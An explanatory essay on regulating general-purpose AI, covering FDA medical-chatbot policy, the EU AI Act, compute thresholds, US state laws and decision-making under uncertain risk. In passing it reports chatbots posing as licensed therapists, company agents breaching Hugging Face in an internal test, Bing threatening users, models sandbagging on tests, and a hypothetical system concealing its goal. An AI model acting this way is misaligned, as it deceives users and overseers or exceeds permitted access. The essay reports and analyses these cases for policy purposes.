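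A chatbot that answers any medical question has no such boundary. One person may ask it what a blood pressure reading means, and another may ask whether chest pain requires an ambulance. If the FDA accepted a developer's claim that the chatbot only provides information, it would not regulate the chatbot for either use. If the FDA instead classified the chatbot by the questions people ask, it would be a device for every disease, and no developer could run enough trials to support such broad use.

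OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, uses people's own health records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says in its marketing that the product is not a diagnostic tool. *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that a company cannot escape FDA regulation just by describing its product this way.

The FDA had avoided the question in November 2025, when its advisory committee on digital health met to discuss generative AI for mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The committee's chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools, but members of the public raised them. Two researchers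 said many people use general-purpose models for mental-health support and many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee instead considered a hypothetical language model that doctors could prescribe as a therapist for adults aged 22 or over who had major depression and were not in therapy. This again gave the model a fixed use and a known population. The FDA then asked what would change if the maker sold it without a prescription, let it diagnose people itself, or extended it to several conditions related to sadness. Members were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They also warned that the product's function should not shift from its intended use. A language model's function can shift without any decision by the maker, because a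 patient can start talking about something else.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the new guidance keeps many of the agency's existing policies. Congress has excluded some of this software from device regulation. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* explains that software may qualify for the exclusion if it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice. A chatbot that a patient uses alone does not meet this condition.

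*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither this guidance nor a companion document on wellness products specifically mentions AI, although Commissioner Marty Makary presented both as promoting AI innovation. Makary said on television that "we're not going to outrun that lion", referring to products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google.

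### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA returned to the problem on 18 August 2026 with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency considers the limits of such a device's intended use uncertain and testing every possible input impractical. A device may also begin a conversation by giving information and end it by telling a patient what to do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such advice less directive.

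The FDA is exploring an approach based on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first be tested on medical knowledge, safety and communication. Its maker would then show that it works in real or realistic conditions. This might mean running it on past patients' records, running it silently alongside normal care or, where the risk justified it, conducting a prospective study. The agency would judge the risk by how much the device does on its own and how much harm a wrong output could cause.

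A high exam score is weaker evidence of practical skill in a language model than in a person, which weakens the comparison with doctors and makes evidence from clinical use more important. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit a product whose uses are hard to list, but only if someone does the monitoring. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders published a large test of it.

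Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA still expects to assess generative AI devices by their intended use and risk. In 2026 the FDA gave at least two generative AI products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but is not approval. Both products write draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check, so each has one defined use.

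The discussion paper creates no new requirements, and formal guidance is still to come. The comment period closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by 3 November.

### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted systems by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as some social scoring by governments, and it listed high-risk uses that included hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. A company selling a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, document it, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. These duties depended on the system's "intended purpose", much as American device rules depend on intended use.

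The proposal had no category for a model that could both mark essays and screen job applicants. EU governments added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added its own rules for such models in 2023. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept the list of high-risk uses and added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

Under that chapter, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build products on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP),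 or single steps of arithmetic. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due to start that month, but an amending law postponed some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The high-risk duties, which were the original core of the Act, will therefore take effect after the general-purpose chapter that legislators added.

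The delay is only weak evidence against regulating uses. It happened partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. Those standards have to define what counts as accurate or well documented for very different systems, which takes time even when each system has only one use.

Incident reports under the EU AI Act may miss some of the most important events involving general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to argue that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law in light of its purpose. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that revealed a dangerous ability but did little damage might not count. The Act's definition of a general-purpose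 model also excludes models used only for research and development before release.

### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic in a model's training. For a typical language model, the total is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is more than three times the EU's threshold but only about a third of the 10²⁶ used in California.

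Caputo (2025) explains why regulators liked this measure. Training a large model takes so many resources that governments can see which companies are doing it, and scaling laws let them estimate roughly how capable the result will be. Regulators could then prepare in advance and place the burden on companies that can afford it. But scaling laws do not reliably predict particular skills, so a threshold can identify a powerful model but not whether it has a specific skill, such as the ability to help someone break into a bank.

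Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found no research suggesting that 10²⁶ training operations marks a particularly dangerous level. They accept that laws often use rough proxies, but argue that this one is getting worse. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, improved partly by spending more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. A smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many leading models at coding and mathematics, and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company can also run dozens of small models together, and nobody has shown that such a group is safer than one large model.

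The threshold will cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. If regulators never raise it, they will spend their limited time on models far behind the best ones. If they raise it often, they must keep deciding how much computation is dangerous, which changes with each new training method. The EU lets the Commission adjust its threshold to account for improvements in algorithms and hardware, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

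Even counting the operations is difficult. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses its output to train a smaller model with 2 × 10²⁵. The smaller model alone falls well below California's threshold. If the regulator also counts the larger model's training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the smaller model is covered. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting such "teacher" models, and warns that developers could evade oversight if the rules left out abandoned branches of training or repeated computations.

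Ball and Ramakrishnan raise further questions, such as how to count the training of a model that keeps learning after release. Two states might write the same number into law and still disagree about which models it covers.

The measure is still useful despite these objections. A regulator can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, but not its error rate. The EU also uses the measure only as a presumption, so the Commission can correct some of the mistakes it produces. The measure works best for choosing which models to examine first.

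### Colorado replaces its law on high-risk uses

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. It would have applied to systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. Its main requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, were reasonable care by developers and users of these systems, and annual impact assessments.

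On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. It drops both requirements and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) lists transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review as what remains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

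An impact assessment requires a company to foresee what a system will do, which is difficult if the system is a chatbot that staff use for many purposes. The company needs much less foresight to tell someone that a machine influenced a decision and to have a person review that decision. The duties Colorado kept are therefore the ones that transfer most easily to general-purpose models, although its legislators also wanted to reduce the burden on business.

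A Texas bill, HB 1709, shows how broadly a law on specific uses can apply. It covered both narrow systems and general-purpose models, and it required risk plans and impact assessments for anything that could materially affect access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have had to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. The same might have applied if a manager had used a chatbot to draft the job description. Texas stopped actively considering the bill in March 2025.

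### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 was the best-known American attempt to regulate models directly. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or using sensitive data.

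A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its duties are lighter and mostly concern openness. Developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Newsom had objected to size as a measure of danger, but he apparently still thought it could help decide who should disclose information.

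New York's RAISE Act was amended to be more like SB 53, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also targets developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, counts three states that have enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks.

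| Law | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | High-risk systems in important decisions about people | Use |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tools that materially influence such decisions | Use |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Model |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Model and company |
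| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Model and company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Model and company |

A published safety framework may still be inadequate. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That claim is too strong if it includes Europe, because the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. It is a fairer criticism of the state laws, which rely heavily on plans written by the developers.

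### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than SB 53 and make the company the main target of regulation. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general AI systems. They leave narrow systems to other laws and do not claim that rules on companies should be the only rules on AI.

Some researchers compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve each new drug separately because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators also supervise the bank. A widely used AI model resembles the bank's products because its safety depends on how the developer monitors it, updates it and responds to new attacks.

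Some dangers arise inside a developer's organization rather than from a released model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or use a powerful model internally before selling it. A law that applies only when a company releases a large model could miss all of these. The agents that reached Hugging Face were part of a test inside OpenAI, so a duty on OpenAI would fit that case better than a duty on hospitals or banks that buy its products.

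Regulating companies also avoids some arguments about definitions. If a law requires a report on every new model, someone has to decide whether an updated version, or an old model with new tools, counts as new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's plan, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems. It would also report big decisions between those dates. They also warn against a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability, because it would give developers a reason not to look for one.

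The obvious way to avoid a law based on annual spending is to divide the spending among several companies so that each stays below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few developers. Annual spending is still a proxy for danger, but they expect it to change more slowly than training methods and to be easier for legislators to follow.

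A dangerous model from a small company is a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach will be necessary but not sufficient if dangerous abilities spread widely. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, apart from large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. This could matter soon if publicly available models are as close behind the best ones as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate.

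The approach also leaves open how strict the rules should be. A company might only have to disclose its tests, or government inspectors might supervise it as closely as they do a nuclear power station. Lawfare describes an intermediate proposal that would require every frontier developer to follow the rules of an industry body overseen by a government supervisor. The main worries are that companies would control the body or that its rules would be stifling.

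### Risk within a field, and uses nobody can foresee

Narayanan and Kapoor object to both use-based and model-based rules in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that calling a whole field such as insurance or hiring "high-risk" may be a mistake, because risk may vary more within a field than between fields. An insurer might use AI to decide whether to pay a claim or to turn a scanned form into text. Scanning forms is about as harmless in insurance as in any other business.

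Recent rules partly address this objection. The EU AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they do only a narrow procedural task or do not materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. Colorado's new law also depends on a tool's influence on a decision. The FDA's two proposed scales would separate a harmless medical function from a dangerous one. All three still require someone to specify what the system does, and a general-purpose system may do both low-risk and high-risk tasks in the same conversation.

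Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting the burden on model developers because a developer cannot know every setting in which people will use its model. It would be unreasonable to make OpenAI responsible for how one hospital arranges its night shift around a chatbot. The EU AI Act deals with this by dividing the work. The developer passes information to the companies that build on its model, and a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties for that use.

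This division works well when a business chooses the purpose, but it leaves a gap when a member of the public uses a general chatbot for a serious purpose. FDA regulation has the same gap when patients consult a chatbot at home.

They also criticize laws that classify every decision as either fully automated or not. A bank might let software approve small loans while staff check samples and review unusual cases. If the law treats this like a system with no oversight, the bank has less reason to develop better ways of supervising the software.

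Narayanan and Kapoor do not offer these points as arguments against regulation. They think regulators are right to concentrate on use rather than development, with exceptions such as transparency. Clear rules can speed up adoption, as they did for small drones in the United States after the Federal Aviation Administration set requirements in 2016. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people on both sides of the debate support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but said they had not yet seen concrete federal action on these measures.

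Of the regulatory tools designed for specific uses, those that help people learn about a system after its release worked best for general-purpose models, while those that depended on a complete description of the system's intended use worked poorly.

| Tool | With a narrow system | With a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Describes the system's purpose, data and accuracy | Carried over. The EU AI Act requires it for models, and SB 53 requires published frameworks from large developers |
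| Incident reports | Record injuries and malfunctions | Carried over, but may miss break-ins or near misses that cause little damage |
| Audits | Check one task against records | Partly carried over. Auditors can check a company's procedures and a sample of tasks |
| Monitoring after release | Compares predictions with outcomes | Carried over and more important, but harder because uses keep changing |
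| Human review | Lets a person challenge a decision | Carried over where an organization makes the decision, but not in private use |
| Fixed purpose | Determines which rules apply and what to test | Did not carry over, unless a company builds a product with one job |
| Error rate on a known population | Summarizes how often the system is wrong | Did not carry over to the model as a whole, though testers can measure it for one use |

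## Choosing policies when the probabilities are disputed

Incident reports, monitoring and published safety plans help regulators learn about general-purpose models after release. But a government also has to decide how much to restrict or prepare before that information arrives, while forecasters' estimates of the danger still differ by a factor of 100. It can look for policies that work reasonably well across the whole range of estimates instead of settling on one.

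### Acting early and acting late

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1900 could have limited the role of cars, but they had little idea how much smog and how many deaths cars would cause. By 1970 planners knew, but millions of people lived in suburbs where they needed a car to buy food. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and favouring decisions that are easy to reverse.

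The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

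Collingridge was concerned with effects that nobody could yet know. With AI, some of the missing evidence already exists, but only the developers have it. They know what data they used, which safety problems came up during training and how their models did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. A government can obtain this evidence by requiring disclosure, without waiting for harm to occur.

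### Two models of learning about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. In their model, an economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old, safe technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

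Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If the initial probability of a disaster is μ₀, and a disaster that is coming arrives at rate λ, then the probability after *t* quiet years is

μ(*t*) = μ₀e^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a probability of 20% and an average wait of 20 years, so λ is 0.05. The probability then falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the new technology once its immediate gain exceeds

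μ(*t*) × λ × η × *L*,

where η is the chance that the sector could not switch back and *L* is everything it would lose by being stuck.

They set η at 50% and let the yearly damage range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower here when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a few years' delay matters relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

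Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, a social network can profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. They see this as support for the EU AI Act's approach of setting stricter rules for high-risk uses.

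The model still depends on disputed probabilities. Its 20% chance of disaster is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also counts lesser disasters. Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody has good values for the parameters. The 40- and 60-year figures therefore illustrate how caution can be beneficial, but should not serve as a timetable.

The model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, that harms appear only through use. His model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

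Suppose, to put invented numbers into Gans' model, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 5 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm, μ, was below 20%. If full adoption is certain to reveal any harm, and people can then stop, its expected value is

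1 − 5μ + 0.9(1 − μ).

This is positive for any μ below about 32%, so a government that expected AI to do more harm than good might still allow it for a while to find out. If people cannot stop, full adoption makes sense only when μ is below about 12%, and a limited trial is worthwhile up to about 23%.

Which model is more useful depends on the harm. Researchers learned how badly Epic's sepsis model performed by studying hospitals that were using it, and a hospital can switch off an alert. Gans also points out that a laboratory can miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour, such as students losing motivation when a chatbot can do their homework. But if a system concealed its goal until it was powerful, people would not discover the danger through use, as his model assumes, and years of harmless use would give them false confidence. The case for delay is strongest where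 a harm is irreversible and researchers can study it without releasing the system.

### A worked decision

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that advanced AI will prove either manageable or hard to control, and that a government has three options. It can restrict development now, wait, or prepare. Preparing means paying for defences and monitoring now, and agreeing in advance which findings would trigger restrictions. The losses, in arbitrary units, are:

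| | AI proves manageable | AI proves hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 10 | 30 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare with triggers | 3 | 50 |

If *p* is the probability that AI is hard to control, the expected loss is 10 + 20*p* for restricting, 100*p* for waiting and 3 + 47*p* for preparing. Waiting has the lowest expected loss if *p* is below about 6%, preparing if *p* is between about 6% and 26%, and restricting if *p* is higher.

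The government therefore needs only a range for *p*. Two advisers who put it at 10% and 20% can both recommend preparing even though their estimates differ, but advisers who put it at 1% and 40% will still disagree about what to do.

Another rule, minimax regret, does not use probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. If AI proves manageable, the best choice was to wait, so restricting has a regret of 10 and preparing a regret of 3. If AI proves hard to control, the best choice was to restrict, so waiting has a regret of 70 and preparing a regret of 20. The rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is restricting, with 10, compared with 20 for preparing and 70 for waiting.

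Minimax regret would select the same policy even if *p* were one in a million, which is a serious weakness. Its choice is also sensitive to the losses. If the loss from restricting when AI proves manageable is 25 instead of 10, the largest regret for restricting becomes 25 and the rule selects preparing. With the same change, preparing has the lowest expected loss for any *p* from 6% to 52%.

People dispute the losses as well as the probabilities. Someone who counts future generations might multiply every loss in the hard-to-control column by ten, and would then restrict AI if *p* was above about 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely. If restricting led to a loss above 50 when AI was hard to control, preparing would be better than restricting in both columns, whatever the value of *p*. So agreeing on what restrictions would do may sometimes matter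 more than agreeing on the probability.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Resilience would reduce the damage if things went wrong. If it cut every loss in the hard-to-control column by 40%, the government in the example should wait when *p* is below 9% and restrict only when *p* is above 37%. Gans finds a related effect in the version of his model where people learn through use. The more a government invests in limiting harm, the less it gains from discovering that harm early.

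In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution are meant to prevent harm, liability makes someone pay for it afterwards, and resilience helps society withstand it. Narayanan and Kapoor think prevention is poorly suited to AI because AI's risks are hard to establish before people use it. Liability has problems too, since it is often unclear what caused an injury and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful development.

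They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

| Group | Examples | If AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building capacity | Research on risks, technical expertise in government, public understanding of AI | Still helps |
| Specific defences | Early warning systems, AI tools for defenders, reports of harm, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
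| Spreading access and control | Open models, competition between companies, several regulators instead of one | May make matters worse |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The name slightly overstates the case, because money spent on teaching people about AI can't be spent on hospitals. But these policies cost little compared with a ban, and people who disagree about superintelligence can support all three. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments that pursue the fourth group to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

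They oppose nonproliferation measures such as licences and bans on open models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that falling training costs would force governments to adopt ever harsher controls. Relying on a few models could also create single points of failure. In the 2000s, for example, so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect a large share of them.

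Open competition may not remove the danger of relying on a few models, since rival chatbots might still fail together. Bengio and colleagues report that models from different developers can share weaknesses because separately built systems seem to process information in similar ways.

Thompson had left open which "extraordinary regulations" AI might justify. In their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore proposed three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

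- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet observed.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger justification for an intervention the more of these signs it shows. They consider American limits on exporting advanced chips modest, and they rank voluntary tests before a model's release low. A rule requiring government approval for every new model would rank much higher. They ask people who want extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, because otherwise each new capability could become a reason for further controls.

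They give two American examples from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

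These cases show that governments can overestimate the danger of spreading information. They are weaker evidence about the most dangerous AI systems, because encryption mainly protects people, while a system that finds flaws in software can help attackers as much as defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the counterexample of dynamite, which terrorists began using soon after its invention, leading Americans to accept more government surveillance.

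The main objection to resilience is that it may be too slow. Attackers may get a new capability within months, while a hospital can take years to replace faulty software. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, which the American federal government does badly. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more quickly.

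The short delay that nonproliferation offers could still make resilience more effective, for example if limiting access to a model gave hospitals and power companies three months to repair their software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could give defenders time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Their disagreement with Thompson is therefore partly about how long such limits should last and who should impose them. Resilience is less useful against an irreversible loss of control, because recovering from a disaster requires institutions that have survived it.

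### Gathering evidence first

Better evidence could narrow the range for *p*. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They set four goals: a list of the ways AI could do harm, research on how much AI adds to each danger, a list of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. Many of the same researchers developed the argument in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), writing that evidence should shape policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence.

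In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to the 2024 article and to politicians who made similar appeals. They accept that policy needs evidence but warn that demanding too much before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it. For example, a legislature might reject a reporting rule because there are few reports of harm, even though there are few reports because no rule requires them.

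They also think the existing evidence is biased. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily. They can count a model's openly insulting statements about a group of people fairly easily, but subtler prejudice in the words it associates with that group is much harder to detect.

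An absence of disasters is also not proof of safety. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues believe those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. Those warnings show that evidence of danger can exist before a disaster.

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, which emphasized scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 signatories had company ties that the article did not disclose. Since October 2024, the article has carried a general note about unlisted affiliations. These ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

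The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies, but a duty to report accidents commits a government to very little. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do much more to meet them. California's choices fit both arguments fairly well. Governor Newsom appealed to evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, and he later signed SB 53, a lighter bill that requires disclosure.

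The remaining disagreement is about what to do if the evidence stays incomplete. Suppose a government has required reports for five years and experts still put *p* anywhere from 5% to 40%. If the government followed Bommasani and colleagues' standard, it would probably not strictly limit AI development. Casper and colleagues warn that this approach systematically neglects unprecedented dangers. Neither standard specifies how large a danger must be before a government may act on weak evidence, a threshold that depends on how people value the outcomes.

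Better reporting has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, recommends that policymakers set up systems for leading developers to report evidence about risks. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on how criminals actually use AI, because the AI Incident Database relies on news reports and misses what journalists don't cover. They also suggest judging any AI policy partly by how much people will learn from it. By that standard, open models have the advantage that outsiders can study them, but a company can more easily monitor how people use a model kept on its own servers.

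The strongest objection to relying on evidence is that it may come too late when a harm is sudden and permanent. More reports would help show how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice, but they would be much less informative about a system more capable than any yet built.

### If-then commitments

A government or company can also decide in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises stronger security, limits on access and constant monitoring if a model could significantly help a beginner make and use a biological weapon. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do about it. The developer also gives up little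 by making the promise if no such model appears.

Many developers have published plans of this kind, and 12 companies issued or updated one in 2025. Most of the plans cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and systems that act on their own. They differ in their thresholds, how often the company tests its models and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well such measures work in practice, partly because companies report few incidents.

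Anthropic's earlier policy set safety levels, each with security measures that a model had to meet. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

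Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival without making the world much safer. But competition is likely to be most intense when a dangerous capability is within reach, which is when the promise was supposed to matter. A commitment that depends on the company's lead therefore gives the public little protection in a close race. Competitors could make the same promise together, or a law could require it, but either way someone outside the companies would need to check that they were keeping it.

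OpenAI did more to follow its policy. Its framework, as Bengio and colleagues described it in February 2026, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place. It reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

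On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to be rated at that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing a restricted version to customers two days later.

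The threshold led OpenAI to pause some work and hold back the most dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold and decided when Astra had crossed it and when the safeguards were good enough. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. The restriction is also a form of nonproliferation, although it came from a company rather than a government. It may give defenders a head start, but only until another developer releases a model with similar abilities.

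If-then commitments also need reliable tests, because they work only if someone notices that a model has reached a trigger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have deliberately underperformed on tests. Tests can also miss problems even when models do not underperform deliberately. In one study, training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

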